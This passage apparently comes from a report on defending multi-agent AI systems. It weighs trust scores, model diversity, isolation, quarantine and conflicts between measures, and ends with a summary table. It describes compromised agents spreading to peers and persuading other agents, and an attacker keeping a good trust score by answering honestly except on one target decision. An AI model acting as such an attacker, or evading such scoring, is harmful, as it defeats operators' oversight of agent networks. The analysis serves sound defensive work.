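| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed scores are worse than none against a patient attacker, because the other agents are instructed to believe it. Updating the scores undoes much of the damage, but for three of the five models the attacker still did better than with no scores. This is a worst case because the attacker must know when the warm-up takes place. Updating scores without a warm-up avoids this attack, but it did not help MiniMax-M2.5.

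The larger obstacle is that scoring requires known answers. An operator can give test questions to a system that picks software tools, but one that approves loans may wait years to learn which decisions were right. An attacker that targets only one decision can also keep its good score by answering everything else honestly. Anyone who controls the scores also controls the discussion, so the scorer is another component that the operator has to protect separately.

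### Several models and suppliers

Using several models reduces the damage that one flaw can do. Suppose each model has a 0.5% chance per year of a flaw that compromises all the agents running on it, and the system fails when it loses 30% of its agents. With one model, the system fails in 0.5% of years. With five models that each run a fifth of the agents, two models have to have such a flaw in the same year, and the risk drops to about 0.025%. But if the system fails when it loses 10% of its agents, a flaw in any of the five is enough, and the risk rises to 2.5%.

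Models also differ in how well they resist attack. In the laboratory of Peigné and colleagues, systems without a defence avoided the explosion in 86% of runs with GPT-4 Turbo and in 50% with GPT-4o mini. Each run used a single model, but an attacker who can choose where to enter a mixed system will presumably choose the weakest model. Mixing models is therefore most useful where no single agent can do much harm, as in a vote, but it is risky where one compromised agent can reach a critical component.

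The calculation assumes that flaws occur independently. Models trained on similar data may share weaknesses, in which case five suppliers offer less protection than calculated. Each additional supplier also requires another set of updates and tests.

### Isolation and quarantine

Isolation restricts what an agent can receive from others, while quarantine removes an agent after it has been compromised. Both reduce the number of agents that each compromised agent converts. If a compromised agent has five contacts a day and converts 40% of them, the operator has to quarantine it within 12 hours on average to keep the reproduction number below one. Halving its contacts extends that limit to 24 hours.

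There is little direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues' sandbox stopped every attempt in their tests of OpenClaw. But Jing and colleagues, who surveyed work up to June 2026, found that research on isolating agents from one another and on repairing lasting memory was less systematic than research on attacks by users. They ask that future tests record completed tasks and overhead as well as safety. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation between tasks in the agents it examined, which could still see one tool's results while using the next. It proposes giving each tool only the data it needs.

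Quarantine also removes healthy agents by mistake. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are compromised, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. The operator then isolates nine compromised agents and about 50 healthy ones. If the system has only 5% spare capacity, losing those 59 agents overloads the rest, and the quarantine itself causes the system to fail.

*INFA-Guard* (2026) replaces suspected attackers with copies of a trusted agent to avoid such gaps, and removes harmful content from the replies of agents the attackers have influenced. This keeps the network whole, but each copy has the trusted agent's role and memory, so the group may lose a specialist when an agent is replaced.

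Before a quarantined agent returns, Matsuoka recommends rebuilding its memory, changing its login details and checking that the compromise has not come back from a peer or a backup.

### When measures work against each other

The links that help a system recover can also spread the failure. The cure in *Cowpox* spreads through the same conversations as the malicious image, so an operator who cuts those links to slow the outbreak also blocks the cure. Restoring a lost memory from a backup can also bring back the compromise.

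Dividing a system into compartments similarly limits the use of its spare capacity. A common pool of 1,000 agents with 20% to spare can lose 166 of them without being overloaded. If the operator divides it into 20 closed compartments of 50, nine failures in one compartment are enough to overload that compartment. Letting compartments share spare capacity solves this problem, but it also allows an overload to spread between them.

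An operator can ease some of these conflicts by using the measures in the right order. Cutting links early, while few agents are compromised, and reopening them one at a time after cleanup keeps most of the benefit of both isolating agents and letting them communicate. No experiment has yet tested such a sequence on a large population of agents.

| Failure | Best-supported measure | Evidence | Main cost |
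|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Separate networks, each well below the critical fraction | Traffic model | Duplicate systems, less shared information |
| Amplifying | Agents that damp disturbances | Ring-road experiments, weaker motorway trial | Longer gaps, so less capacity |
| Overloading | Limits on requests, load shedding and spare capacity | Calculations and grid models | Waiting, lost service for some users, idle equipment |
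| Spreading | Sandboxed tools, with hubs protected first | Tests on agents, network models | Less access to tools, more cautious hubs |
| Holding out | Limits on how many conversations one agent has | Inferred from simulations, untested as a defence | Slower coordination |
| False votes | At least 3f + 1 voters to withstand f faulty ones | Mathematical proof | Four agents to withstand one fault |
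| Persuasion | Trust scores with random updates | Tests on small groups | Questions with known answers, a scorer to protect |
| Correlated compromise | Several models and suppliers, each below the critical fraction | Calculation | More ways in, more to maintain |
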